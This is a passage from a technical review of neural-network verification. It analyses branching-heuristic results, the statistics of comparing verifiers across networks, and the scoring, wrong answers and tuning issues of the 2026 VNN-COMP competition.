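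The NAP result also depends heavily on the settings. Davis and colleagues varied a parameter that they label depth, although it appears to be the number of levels that use lookahead, since the results for a value of five are identical to the main results. The number of solved NAP instances changed as follows:

| Lookahead levels | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP instances solved | 36 | 36 | 47 | 36 | 36 | 45 |

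With four or six levels, the gain over BaBSR would have been 20% instead of 57%. It is hard to see why five levels should be so much better than four or six, especially given the times. If the 47 instances solved with five levels include the 36 solved with four, the other 11 took only about 10 seconds each with five levels but remained unsolved after 30 minutes with four. A few early splits may have decided whether these proofs were easy or practically impossible, or some runs may have failed for technical reasons.

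If Davis and colleagues chose five levels because that setting did best on these instances, part of its lead is probably luck. But an earlier version of their paper reported the five-level results without the other Marabou settings, so they may have settled on five levels first. Whatever the reason for the choice, if 36 is the typical result, 57% overestimates what lookahead would gain on new NAP instances.

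The NAP result is better evidence that lookahead outperforms BaBSR than of how large the advantage is. BaBSR solved 30 instances, and lookahead solved more at every setting, including those with shorter and longer shortlists of neurons. The smallest gain was six instances, which would have a p-value of 0.031 if lookahead also solved all 30 that BaBSR did.

Marabou's lookahead can identify stable neurons as well as choose which neuron to split. If both halves of a simulated split show that some other neuron must be active, that neuron is active throughout the region, and Marabou can then treat it as stable. Davis and colleagues call this phase fixing. On NN4Sys, lookahead reduced BaBSR's mean time over solved instances from 127 to 115 seconds, with 80 solved in each case. Without phase fixing, lookahead also solved 80 but averaged 148 seconds, so its choice of neurons did not speed up BaBSR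 there. On NAP, lookahead solved 47 instances with or without phase fixing. The α,β-CROWN experiments isolate the effect of branching better because Davis and colleagues turned off phase fixing, which would have been unsound there.

### DRG against BaBSR and FSB

Li, Song and Li built DRG into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on one GPU. BaBSR is their main baseline because, like DRG, it scores neurons without simulating splits. They include FSB as a reference. The table below gives mean running times in seconds, with medians in brackets.

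| Benchmark | BaBSR | DRG | FSB | Timeouts (BaBSR, DRG, FSB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.80 (8.12) | 7.07 (7.04) | 10.27 (10.29) | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.18 (4.39) | 30.90 (3.04) | 19.61 (3.43) | 3%, 4%, 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.66 (3.93) | 29.37 (3.61) | 26.11 (4.37) | 5%, 4%, 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.53 (0.62) | 9.64 (0.62) | 8.40 (0.72) | 1%, 1%, 1% |

On Wide, DRG's median time is 31% lower than BaBSR's, but its mean time is 23% higher. DRG was faster on most instances but much slower on a few hard ones, which caused one more timeout per 100 instances. A user would prefer DRG for a single typical image and BaBSR for finishing the whole set.

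DRG and BaBSR solved the same number of instances overall, each timing out on eight of the 300 from the three CIFAR-10 networks (100 per network). FSB timed out on five and had the lowest mean time on every benchmark except Deep. The difference of three timeouts could easily be chance, but these data don't show that DRG is better than FSB on hard instances.

Li, Song and Li also report a "win rate", the share of instances on which DRG was at least as good as BaBSR. Because this includes ties, a win rate above 50% does not mean that DRG won more often than BaBSR. On ConvBig, DRG needed no more branches than BaBSR on 99% of instances, but most of these were ties in which neither heuristic had to branch.

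On Base, DRG's win rate for branches is 60%, counting ties as wins, so BaBSR needed fewer branches on the other 40%. The number of ties is unknown, but 34 instances were tied when Li, Song and Li compared DRG with a variant of itself on the same network. If 34 were also tied here, DRG would have needed fewer branches on only 26% of instances, compared with 40% for BaBSR.

Exact ties are much rarer for running times, so the win rates for time are more informative. DRG was at least as fast as BaBSR on 98% of instances for Deep, 93% for Wide and 82% for Base. Such large majorities would almost never occur by chance if the two were equally fast. For ConvBig, the figure was 44%.

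Better branching may explain only part of this speed advantage. On Deep, DRG and FSB each needed no branches on at least half the instances, but DRG's median time was 7.0 seconds and FSB's was 10.3. A branching heuristic can't shorten a proof that needs no branches, so much of that gap probably comes from overhead or other differences between the runs. The same could be true of DRG's one-second lead over BaBSR in median time on Deep, where BaBSR's median was one branch.

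Li, Song and Li also tested the parts of DRG separately. When they measured the gap at the centre of the input region instead of at x*, the mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide. The choice of x* therefore made little difference on Deep. It helped on Wide, but BaBSR averaged only 33,533 branches there. Replacing the coefficient A with the network's ordinary gradient raised the mean on Deep far more, to almost 311,000 branches.

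Another test compared DRG with a symmetric variant that also scores neurons with a positive coefficient. DRG needed fewer branches on 124 instances across the three CIFAR-10 networks, the same number on 167, and more on one. The totals printed in the paper are lower because they leave out the Base network. These results are strong evidence for ignoring neurons with a positive coefficient in α,β-CROWN, at least on these networks.

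The size of that improvement is harder to interpret. Li, Song and Li report that the average number of branches on Base fell from 43,855 with the symmetric variant to 578 with DRG, but elsewhere in the paper they give DRG's average on the same network as 48,757. The average of 578 covers only instances that both variants solved, while the average of 48,757 covers all 100. Both variants solved at most 96 instances, so DRG used no more than about 55,500 of its 4.9 million branches on them. It used about 99% of its branches on the few remaining instances.

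## How much a result depends on the choice of networks

Most of these tests of branching heuristics used between three and six networks. Testing more inputs on the same networks shows more precisely which heuristic does better on them, but it adds little evidence about other networks. If a heuristic works well only on wide networks and the test networks are mostly wide, the results will overstate how well it works in general, and using 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000 won't correct this.

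### The design effect

Results on one network tend to be alike, because a network with few unstable neurons is easy to verify at almost every input. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this likeness. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between networks, so it is 0 if the choice of network makes no difference and 1 if all inputs on a network give the same result. If a researcher tests m inputs on each network and a single result has variance σ², the average for one network has variance

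(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because each result also correlates with the m − 1 others. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of inputs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent inputs that would give an equally precise average.

With five networks, 200 inputs on each and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 1,000 inputs then give only as much precision as about 91 independent ones, and the margin of error for a certified accuracy of 50% is 10.3 percentage points instead of 3.1.

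| Networks | Inputs per network | Total inputs | Effective sample at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 513 |
| 79 | 100 | 7,900 | 1,328 |

With five networks and a correlation of 0.05 between results on the same network, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.05 = 100, however many inputs the researcher adds. This correlation is not extreme, since it arises when certified accuracy averages 50% and varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

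When a researcher compares two verifiers on the same instances, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their results. The difference for each input is +1 if only verifier A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If A certifies 85% of inputs on an easy network and 25% on a hard one, and B certifies 80% and 20%, certified accuracy depends heavily on the network, but A's lead is 5 points on both. Pairing removes the variation between networks in this case, but it does not help if A leads by 10 points on some networks and trails by 10 on others.

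### Counting networks instead of inputs

The constructed example below has five networks with 200 inputs each.

| Network | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 points |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 points |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 1 point |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | −3 points |
| All | 50 | 30 | 2 points |

McNemar's test on the pooled inputs gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the paired interval for A's lead runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. Both calculations treat the inputs as independent, but the differences for inputs on the same network have a correlation of about 0.01. With 200 inputs per network, even this small correlation nearly triples the variance.

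The simplest remedy is to apply the sign test to networks, counting each network as one win or loss. A wins on four networks and loses on one, which gives a p-value of 0.375. As with discordant inputs, at least six networks are needed for a p-value below 0.05. A verifier that wins on every network gets a p-value of 0.25 with three networks and 0.0625 with five, so no result on the three OVAL networks could be significant in this test.

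The sign test ignores the size of each lead. A two-level bootstrap uses it:

1. Draw five networks at random from the five tested, with repeats allowed.
2. For each network drawn, draw 200 of its inputs at random, again with repeats, keeping both verifiers' results for an input together.
3. Compute A's average lead.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

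In the example, this range is roughly −1 to 5 points. Skipping the first step would mean treating the five networks as the only ones of interest, and would give almost the same narrow interval as the pooled calculation.

Five networks are also too few for a reliable estimate of how much the lead varies, and the bootstrap does not fully account for this. An interval based on the t distribution does, by multiplying the standard error of the five leads by 2.78 instead of 1.96. That interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points.

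These wider intervals apply when the claim is about networks in general, as it usually is when a paper proposes a new heuristic. A researcher who claims only that A did better on five named networks doesn't need them.

One method's lead over another can vary greatly between networks, as BaBSR's lead over pseudo-impact did between MNIST networks in Marabou. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports even larger changes for properties that relate several runs of a network. It compares SABRE, which splits on relations between neurons, with two methods that split neurons individually. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SABRE solved 67 instances, while the other two solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR-10 networks, both other methods solved more instances than SABRE.

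### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

The study by König and colleagues is much larger than the usual comparison. They ran eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from public repositories, using each verifier only on the network types it supported in principle. Their main results use a perturbation radius of 0.012, or about 3/255.

Five of the verifiers run on CPUs: BaBSB (an early branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and colleagues), Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet. The other three use GPUs: β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, which comes from the paper that introduced FSB.

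König and colleagues wanted to know what each verifier adds to the others as well as how many instances it solves alone. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v),

the number of instances that only v solves. This measure can undervalue good verifiers. If two verifiers solve the same 80 instances and a third solves 10 others, the marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 10, although losing both of the first two would be a disaster.

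The Shapley value corrects for this. If the verifiers are added one at a time, each is credited with the instances that no earlier verifier solved. A verifier's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For counts of solved instances, this amounts to splitting one point per instance equally among the verifiers that solve it. The Shapley values in the example are therefore 40, 40 and 10.

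The table covers 25 networks per dataset, all with only ReLU neurons, which gives 2,500 instances per dataset. König and colleagues report both measures as shares of the total, calculated separately for CPU and GPU verifiers.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Marginal share | Shapley share | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 307 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
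| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 400 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 915 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 76 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 841 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2,332 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1,828 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,639 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

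No verifier performed best in every case. Among CPU verifiers, VeriNet led on MNIST and Neurify on CIFAR-10, while β-CROWN and BaDNB led the GPU verifiers. The leaders also differed in which instances they solved. On CIFAR-10, König and colleagues combined Neurify and VeriNet, giving each half the usual time, and the pair solved 963 instances. Running alone with the full time limit, Neurify failed to solve at least 48 of these and VeriNet at least 122.

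The marginal shares make the GPU verifiers look more complementary than they were. β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the 2,308 MNIST instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, so the other two added at most 61. MN-BaB's share of 0.69 therefore represents at most 42 of the 2,500 instances. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB missed only 32 of the instances that at least one GPU verifier solved. The best GPU verifier left little for the others to add on either dataset, but a study of MNIST alone would have ranked β-CROWN first, while a study of CIFAR-10 alone would have ranked BaDNB first.

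Much of this reversal has little to do with search. BaDNB's failures on MNIST were technical, and β-CROWN and MN-BaB returned many unexplained errors on CIFAR-10. Every CPU verifier had such errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. The study is therefore strong evidence that the choice of networks can change a ranking of verifiers, but weaker evidence about branching heuristics, because two heuristics in the same verifier can usually run on the same networks.

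The results also depended on the perturbation radius. König and colleagues repeated the tests at eight other radii, from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, most of the other CPU verifiers solved far more instances than Marabou at small radii, but Marabou was competitive or better at large ones. Over all nine radii, Marabou's marginal share among the CPU verifiers rose to 0.44, the highest of the five.

These results help explain why König and colleagues criticise small benchmarks built to test one method. Developers who choose networks that their verifier supports and radii at which it does well can truthfully report a lead that disappears elsewhere. König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition, in which β-CROWN dominated the other GPU verifiers. They suggest that their results differ because they used 79 networks and the competition's robustness benchmarks had only 17. Tuning may also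 explain the difference, because competitors could adapt their programs to the benchmarks in advance, whereas König and colleagues used default settings.

Default settings suit a study of what an ordinary user would experience, but they may understate what each verifier can do. The study also covers only image classifiers, two datasets and input changes limited separately for each pixel. Its interface for running the CPU verifiers contained an outdated version of VeriNet.

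The 79 networks are not independent of one another either. König (2025) lists their sources in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. At least 24 of the 41 MNIST networks come from the repository of ERAN, a verifier that MN-BaB has superseded. Eighteen of those 24 are versions of two basic designs, each trained in three ways with each of three activation functions.

The verifiers have changed as well. Of the eight, only nnenum and the successor to β-CROWN, α,β-CROWN, are among the 13 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. α,β-CROWN now tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and it can branch on functions other than ReLU. Newer entrants include NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 papers on lookahead and partial multi-neuron relaxation still build on Marabou. The 2024 ranking is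 therefore out of date, but its evidence that rankings depend on the networks still holds.

### Why networks differ for a verifier

Width and depth both make verification harder. A wider network has more neurons that could be unstable, and each bound takes longer to compute. In a deeper network, each layer's over-approximation starts from the previous layer's loose ranges, so errors build up.

How a network is trained can affect a result as much as its size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares methods for training networks that verifiers can certify more easily. The simplest, IBP, computes worst-case outputs by passing intervals through the layers, and trains the network against them. CROWN-IBP adds tighter bounds early in training, while SABR and MTL-IBP combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. To check their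 software, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained published configurations of all four methods and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

| Training method | Certified by CROWN | Withstood attack | Left to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29% |
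| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85% |

In a sample of 1,000 images, branch-and-bound would have to handle about 187 on the MTL-IBP network and 43 on the IBP network. Two heuristics that differ clearly on the MTL-IBP network could look identical on the IBP network.

The time limit can also affect how networks compare. In a preliminary experiment, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compared five architectures of different widths and depths with a 300-second limit. The wide version of CNN-7 did very well, but more than half of the best SABR configurations used the standard version. They warn that the short limit may favour smaller models, since larger ones could benefit more from extra time.

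### Training the same network again

Networks with the same architecture and training method can still differ. Training starts from random weights and processes images in random order, and GPU calculations can vary between runs even with the same random seed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained each of their selected configurations with three seeds. The largest standard deviation in accuracy was 0.5 percentage points, and they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points.

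A threshold of 0.5 points is lenient for the most variable configurations. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. The 95% margin for the difference is about 1.4 points, which is larger than some published gains. For example, the original papers report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 of 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR, a difference of 0.40 points.

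Variation between training runs affects a comparison of verifiers less directly, because both verifiers run on the same trained network. But one verifier's lead over the other could change if researchers retrained the network. To measure this, they would have to run both verifiers on several networks trained with the same recipe and compare the leads.

Selection adds bias to this variation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 configurations per method and benchmark but trained each only once during the search, so some of the best-scoring configurations were partly lucky. They also followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test set, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set. Settings chosen on the validation set almost always did worse on the test set than those chosen on the test set. Developers who tune a branching heuristic on the same networks they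 report results on risk the same bias.

They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the set of best configurations unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Researchers could use the time saved to test more networks, but a shorter limit also removes many of the hard instances on which branching heuristics differ most.

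### The same networks year after year

Researchers have used the OVAL networks from 2019 to 2026, and Davis and colleagues tested lookahead on several networks that Wang and colleagues had used five years earlier. Reusing networks, like reusing the first n images, makes results easier to compare and prevents researchers from picking cases that suit a new method. It also lets readers see whether the field is improving. Training new networks for each paper might bring back the self-made benchmarks that König and colleagues criticise.

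This is a good reason to keep a shared set, but not to rely on it alone. Three networks are not a representative sample, and the whole field can overfit to them through repeated use, as it does with images. Adding results on a few networks that nobody used during development would reveal such overfitting while keeping verifiers nearly as easy to compare.

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, observe that verifier developers supply many of the competition's benchmarks and that current tools solve many existing instances easily. Their program, ReluSplitter, makes an existing instance harder without changing what the network computes.

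It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is active and needs no split. ReluSplitter picks a number in that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two:

p = max(0, z − 4.5) and q = max(0, 4.5 − z).

A neuron in an added layer then computes max(0, p − q + 4.5). Since p − q always equals z − 4.5, the result is max(0, z), as before. But z − 4.5 ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so p and q are both unstable. The correct answer to the instance stays the same, so a verifier that gives different answers for the two versions must have made an error.

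Li and Nguyen applied this to 350 instances that verifiers had solved within one or two minutes, and tripled the time limit for the new versions. They also made control versions with the same added neurons but no added instability. For 41 instances from three MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN took 12.6 times as long on average on the new versions as on the originals. Its median time rose by only 10%, so a few instances caused most of the slowdown. On the control versions, it took 7% longer on average, which shows that network size was not the main cause.

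All four verifiers had solved the 41 original instances. On the harder versions, NeuralSAT had no timeouts, nnenum had one, α,β-CROWN had three and Marabou had 13. If the instances are independent, the difference between NeuralSAT and Marabou has a p-value of 0.0002, and the difference between NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN has a p-value of 0.25. On another benchmark, with the OVAL networks, NeuralSAT timed out on many of the harder instances that α,β-CROWN solved, so the ranking of these two again depends on the networks.

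The competition has included a ReluSplitter benchmark since 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its instances come from four older benchmarks, including MNIST and OVAL ones. ReluSplitter can make these older benchmarks show differences between verifiers again, but it doesn't add independent networks, because each new version keeps the original function and property. The added neurons also form pairs that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. For example, exactly one of z − 4.5 and 4.5 − z is positive unless both are zero. A verifier that recognised such pairs could avoid much of the extra work without being any better on ordinary networks.

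The control versions show how sensitive running times are to the way a network is written down. Marabou was faster on the MNIST controls than on the originals, even though the controls had more neurons. On some residual networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on the control but quickly solved both the original and the version with more unstable neurons, although all three compute the same function.

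## What the annual verification competition shows

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, compares whole verifiers on many more kinds of network than most papers do. Developers submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them all on the same instances. The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers. Its main (regular) track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An extended track had six more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include.

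### Rules and scoring

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines of similar price, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual CPUs instead of a GPU. The time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list two 2026 benchmarks that total 11.5 and 15 hours. A verifier earns 10 points for each correct certificate or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an error, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100, count negative totals as zero, and add up the benchmark scores.

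Speed affects a verifier's score only if the verifier reaches the time limit. The organisers gave bonus points to the fastest verifiers in 2021 but had stopped doing so by 2024. On the first 2026 instance from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, took 98.3 seconds, and both earned 10 points.

The competition's rules fix several problems with the tables in papers. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues) reports that in 2020 the teams used their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 CPUs, so the results were not comparable. The organisers have run the verifiers themselves since 2021. Developers choose the settings for their own verifier, so no verifier does badly because a rival chose poor settings for it. The organisers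 also publish the result for every instance, so readers can make paired comparisons.

### The 2026 results

The table shows seven of the 13 verifiers in the regular track.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Solved | Certified | Falsified | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
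| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

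The two verifiers had equal scores on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN scored higher on nine and Vibecheck on two, which gives a p-value of 0.065 in a sign test that treats the benchmarks as independent. Both verifiers solved every instance in ten of the 13 tied benchmarks. Those ten contain 1,804 instances, so the scores could not distinguish the two verifiers on more than half of the regular track.

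Some of the other benchmarks were very close. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances and Vibecheck solved 158. Even if α,β-CROWN solved every instance that Vibecheck did, the resulting 2–0 split would have a p-value of 0.5. On Challenging Certified Training, which Kaulen built from his full-test-set runs, the counts were 38 and 33 out of 60. The most one-sided split possible there is 5–0, with a p-value of 0.0625.

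α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck overall, and 38.9 of those points came from a single benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples on that benchmark and Vibecheck found 22, but neither verifier certified anything there.

The α,β-CROWN team helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but any advantage this gave doesn't explain the tool's lead over Vibecheck. Vibecheck scored slightly higher on those seven, with 646.1 points against 643.9. α,β-CROWN's lead came from the other 17, where it scored 100 on each.

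### How much one instance is worth

Every benchmark counts equally, so an instance is worth more in a small benchmark. If the best verifier solves everything, each instance is worth 8.3 points in Cersyve (12 control problems), 0.54 points in ACAS Xu (186 instances) and 0.09 points in SafeNLP (1,080 instances about classifying sentences). SafeNLP makes up 32% of the instances in the regular track but only 4% of the maximum score. Verifiers can therefore rank differently by total score than by number of solved instances. For example, ACT solved seven more instances than SuperSimple but finished one place lower.

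Brix and colleagues note that adding up benchmark scores favours verifiers that support every benchmark. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, finished seventh in 2026 with results on only 11 benchmarks. If only those 11 had counted, it would have finished third with 1,000 points, ahead of PyRAT (995) and NeuralSAT (948). This comparison may favour Bright, however, because its developers may have entered the benchmarks that suited it best.

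### Solve rates and certified accuracy

The share of instances that a verifier solves in the competition is not a certified accuracy. Many of the benchmarks concern properties other than local robustness, for networks used in database indexing, aircraft control or power grids. Even for image classifiers, the solved instances include those where the verifier found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances but certified only 63.5%. That 63.5% is not a certified accuracy either, because the benchmark's proposers had removed easily certified images, as they also did for TinyImageNet and the vision transformers.

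Kaulen chose the instances in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by how long α,β-CROWN had run on them. For each of six networks, he drew two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out at 1,000 seconds. Timeouts make up 30% of these instances but only 5% of the 60,000 runs from which he drew them. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60 instances, compared with 95% in the earlier runs.

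This selection should work against α,β-CROWN, because it picks out the instances on which α,β-CROWN failed, and another verifier might have solved some of them. It still came first, which makes its result more convincing, but it led Vibecheck by only five instances.

### Why the ranking can't isolate a branching heuristic

α,β-CROWN combines attacks, several bounding methods, cutting planes, an exact solver for small networks, and branching. Vibecheck has its own versions of most of these components. A difference between their scores could come from any of them, or from whether the software supports a particular network.

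SuperSimple, a baseline that Kaulen entered, solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track, without branching. It runs an attack, then computes bounds with CROWN and a tuned version of CROWN. The share of instances that need no branching is probably higher, since SuperSimple had results on only 17 benchmarks. On MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, so a better branching heuristic could add at most one.

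Comparing the same verifier in different years doesn't isolate the effect of branching either, because its developers may also change other parts. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN certified 84 of 200 instances on the vision-transformer benchmark in 2024. It certified 123 in 2026, but other parts of the verifier had changed by then. For example, its developers added a method for 2025 that discards parts of a region already known to be safe and tightens the bounds in earlier layers.

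### Tuning to known benchmarks

Critics of the competition often say that developers adapt their verifiers to its benchmarks. In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues report that many of the most successful verifiers have several strategies with many settings, and that choosing good settings for a new problem can be very hard without detailed knowledge of the verifier. The rules let developers choose settings for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. The results may therefore overstate how well a verifier would work for an ordinary user with a new network.

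The organisers reply that tuning lets teams show the best performance their verifiers can reach. To limit overfitting, they made random instances mandatory in 2022, and developers must fix their settings before they see the final test sets. This prevents tuning to individual inputs but not to networks that are reused each year. It also doesn't help with ACAS Xu, where the 186 combinations of network and property are always the same.

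Brix and colleagues suggest restricting tuning on some benchmarks, or generating random networks as well as random properties, to encourage developers to automate their choice of settings. The competition reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026 still list less tuning as an idea for the future. Some teams already avoid tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say their verifier needs none for the competition, so part of the gap between its results and those of α,β-CROWN may be due to settings rather than algorithms.

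### Wrong answers

A certified count is useful only if the certificates are correct. In the 2026 regular track, Agate gave 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. The other five verifiers gave none.

These counts mix two kinds of error. A verifier can certify an instance that has a counterexample, or report a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The first is far more dangerous because users can't easily check a certificate. Agate's developer attributes some of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such a bug would not make its certificates false.

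A difference in file format can cause hundreds of a verifier's answers to be counted as wrong. In 2024, the organisers first placed NeuralSAT last, with zero points and 281 wrong answers. Brix and colleagues later found that it had written its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one required. After the format was corrected, NeuralSAT scored 1,113.1 points and came second. The organisers planned to run the scoring program when teams submit their verifiers and to stop treating formatting errors as wrong answers.

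Some errors concern certificates. The α,β-CROWN team found that the 2024 version of Marabou was unsound on vision transformers. Marabou passed these problems to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which could wrongly report that no counterexample existed.

The penalty can also change the ranking. On SafeNLP in 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but gave 86 wrong answers. The penalties made its total negative, so it scored zero. If those 86 instances had counted as unsolved, it would have scored 89.2 points on the benchmark and narrowly passed PyRAT for third place overall.

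Even with the penalty, a verifier can score points without proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimisation, and if it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still scored 100 on two benchmarks in 2026, because all its answers there were correct. NNV also includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, but the competition ranks NNV together with deterministic verifiers.

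### Counterexamples near the boundary

In 2025, the organisers found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not another because the machines rounded numbers differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two rankings. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organisers rerun it, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

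Without the tolerance, NNV ranked fifth with 796.4 points and nnenum sixth with 740.3. With it, they swapped places, with nnenum scoring 740.8 and NNV 697.3. The tolerance turned 19 of NNV's certificates into wrong answers, in each case because another verifier's borderline counterexample now counted as valid. Across all the verifiers, it raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, and SobolBox was responsible for most of the increase.

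For 2026, the organisers made the check stricter. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. If the network's output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any verifier that certified the instance loses 150 points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that found the counterexample still earns 10 points, but a verifier that certified the instance loses no points.

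Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and the published totals imply that this happened. An extended-track benchmark on adaptive cruise control has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for certifying 34 of them and Vibecheck for falsifying 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one instance counted as both certified and falsified.

The 2024 results contain a larger contradiction. On TLLVerifyBench, which has 32 instances, the verifier NeVer2 received credit for 23 certificates and α,β-CROWN for 17 counterexamples. That makes 40 results, so the two verifiers must have contradicted each other on at least eight instances, yet neither lost any points. Earlier contests also allowed a tolerance, which might explain this, but eight borderline cases out of 32 would be a lot, so a scoring error is also possible.

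In their review of the first three contests, Brix and colleagues write that few or none of the verifiers were sound in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. A certificate could therefore be false for the deployed network close to a decision boundary. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on CPUs, but in 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU.

### Testing for false certificates

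The organisers can detect a false certificate only if they know the right answer or another verifier finds a counterexample. Four benchmarks in the 2026 regular track had no confirmed counterexamples. A program that immediately certified every instance would have scored 100 on each of these four. It would also have scored about 73 on LinearizeNN, where one of 60 instances had a counterexample, and 4 on MetaRoom. With a total of about 477 points, it would have beaten SobolBox and Agate.

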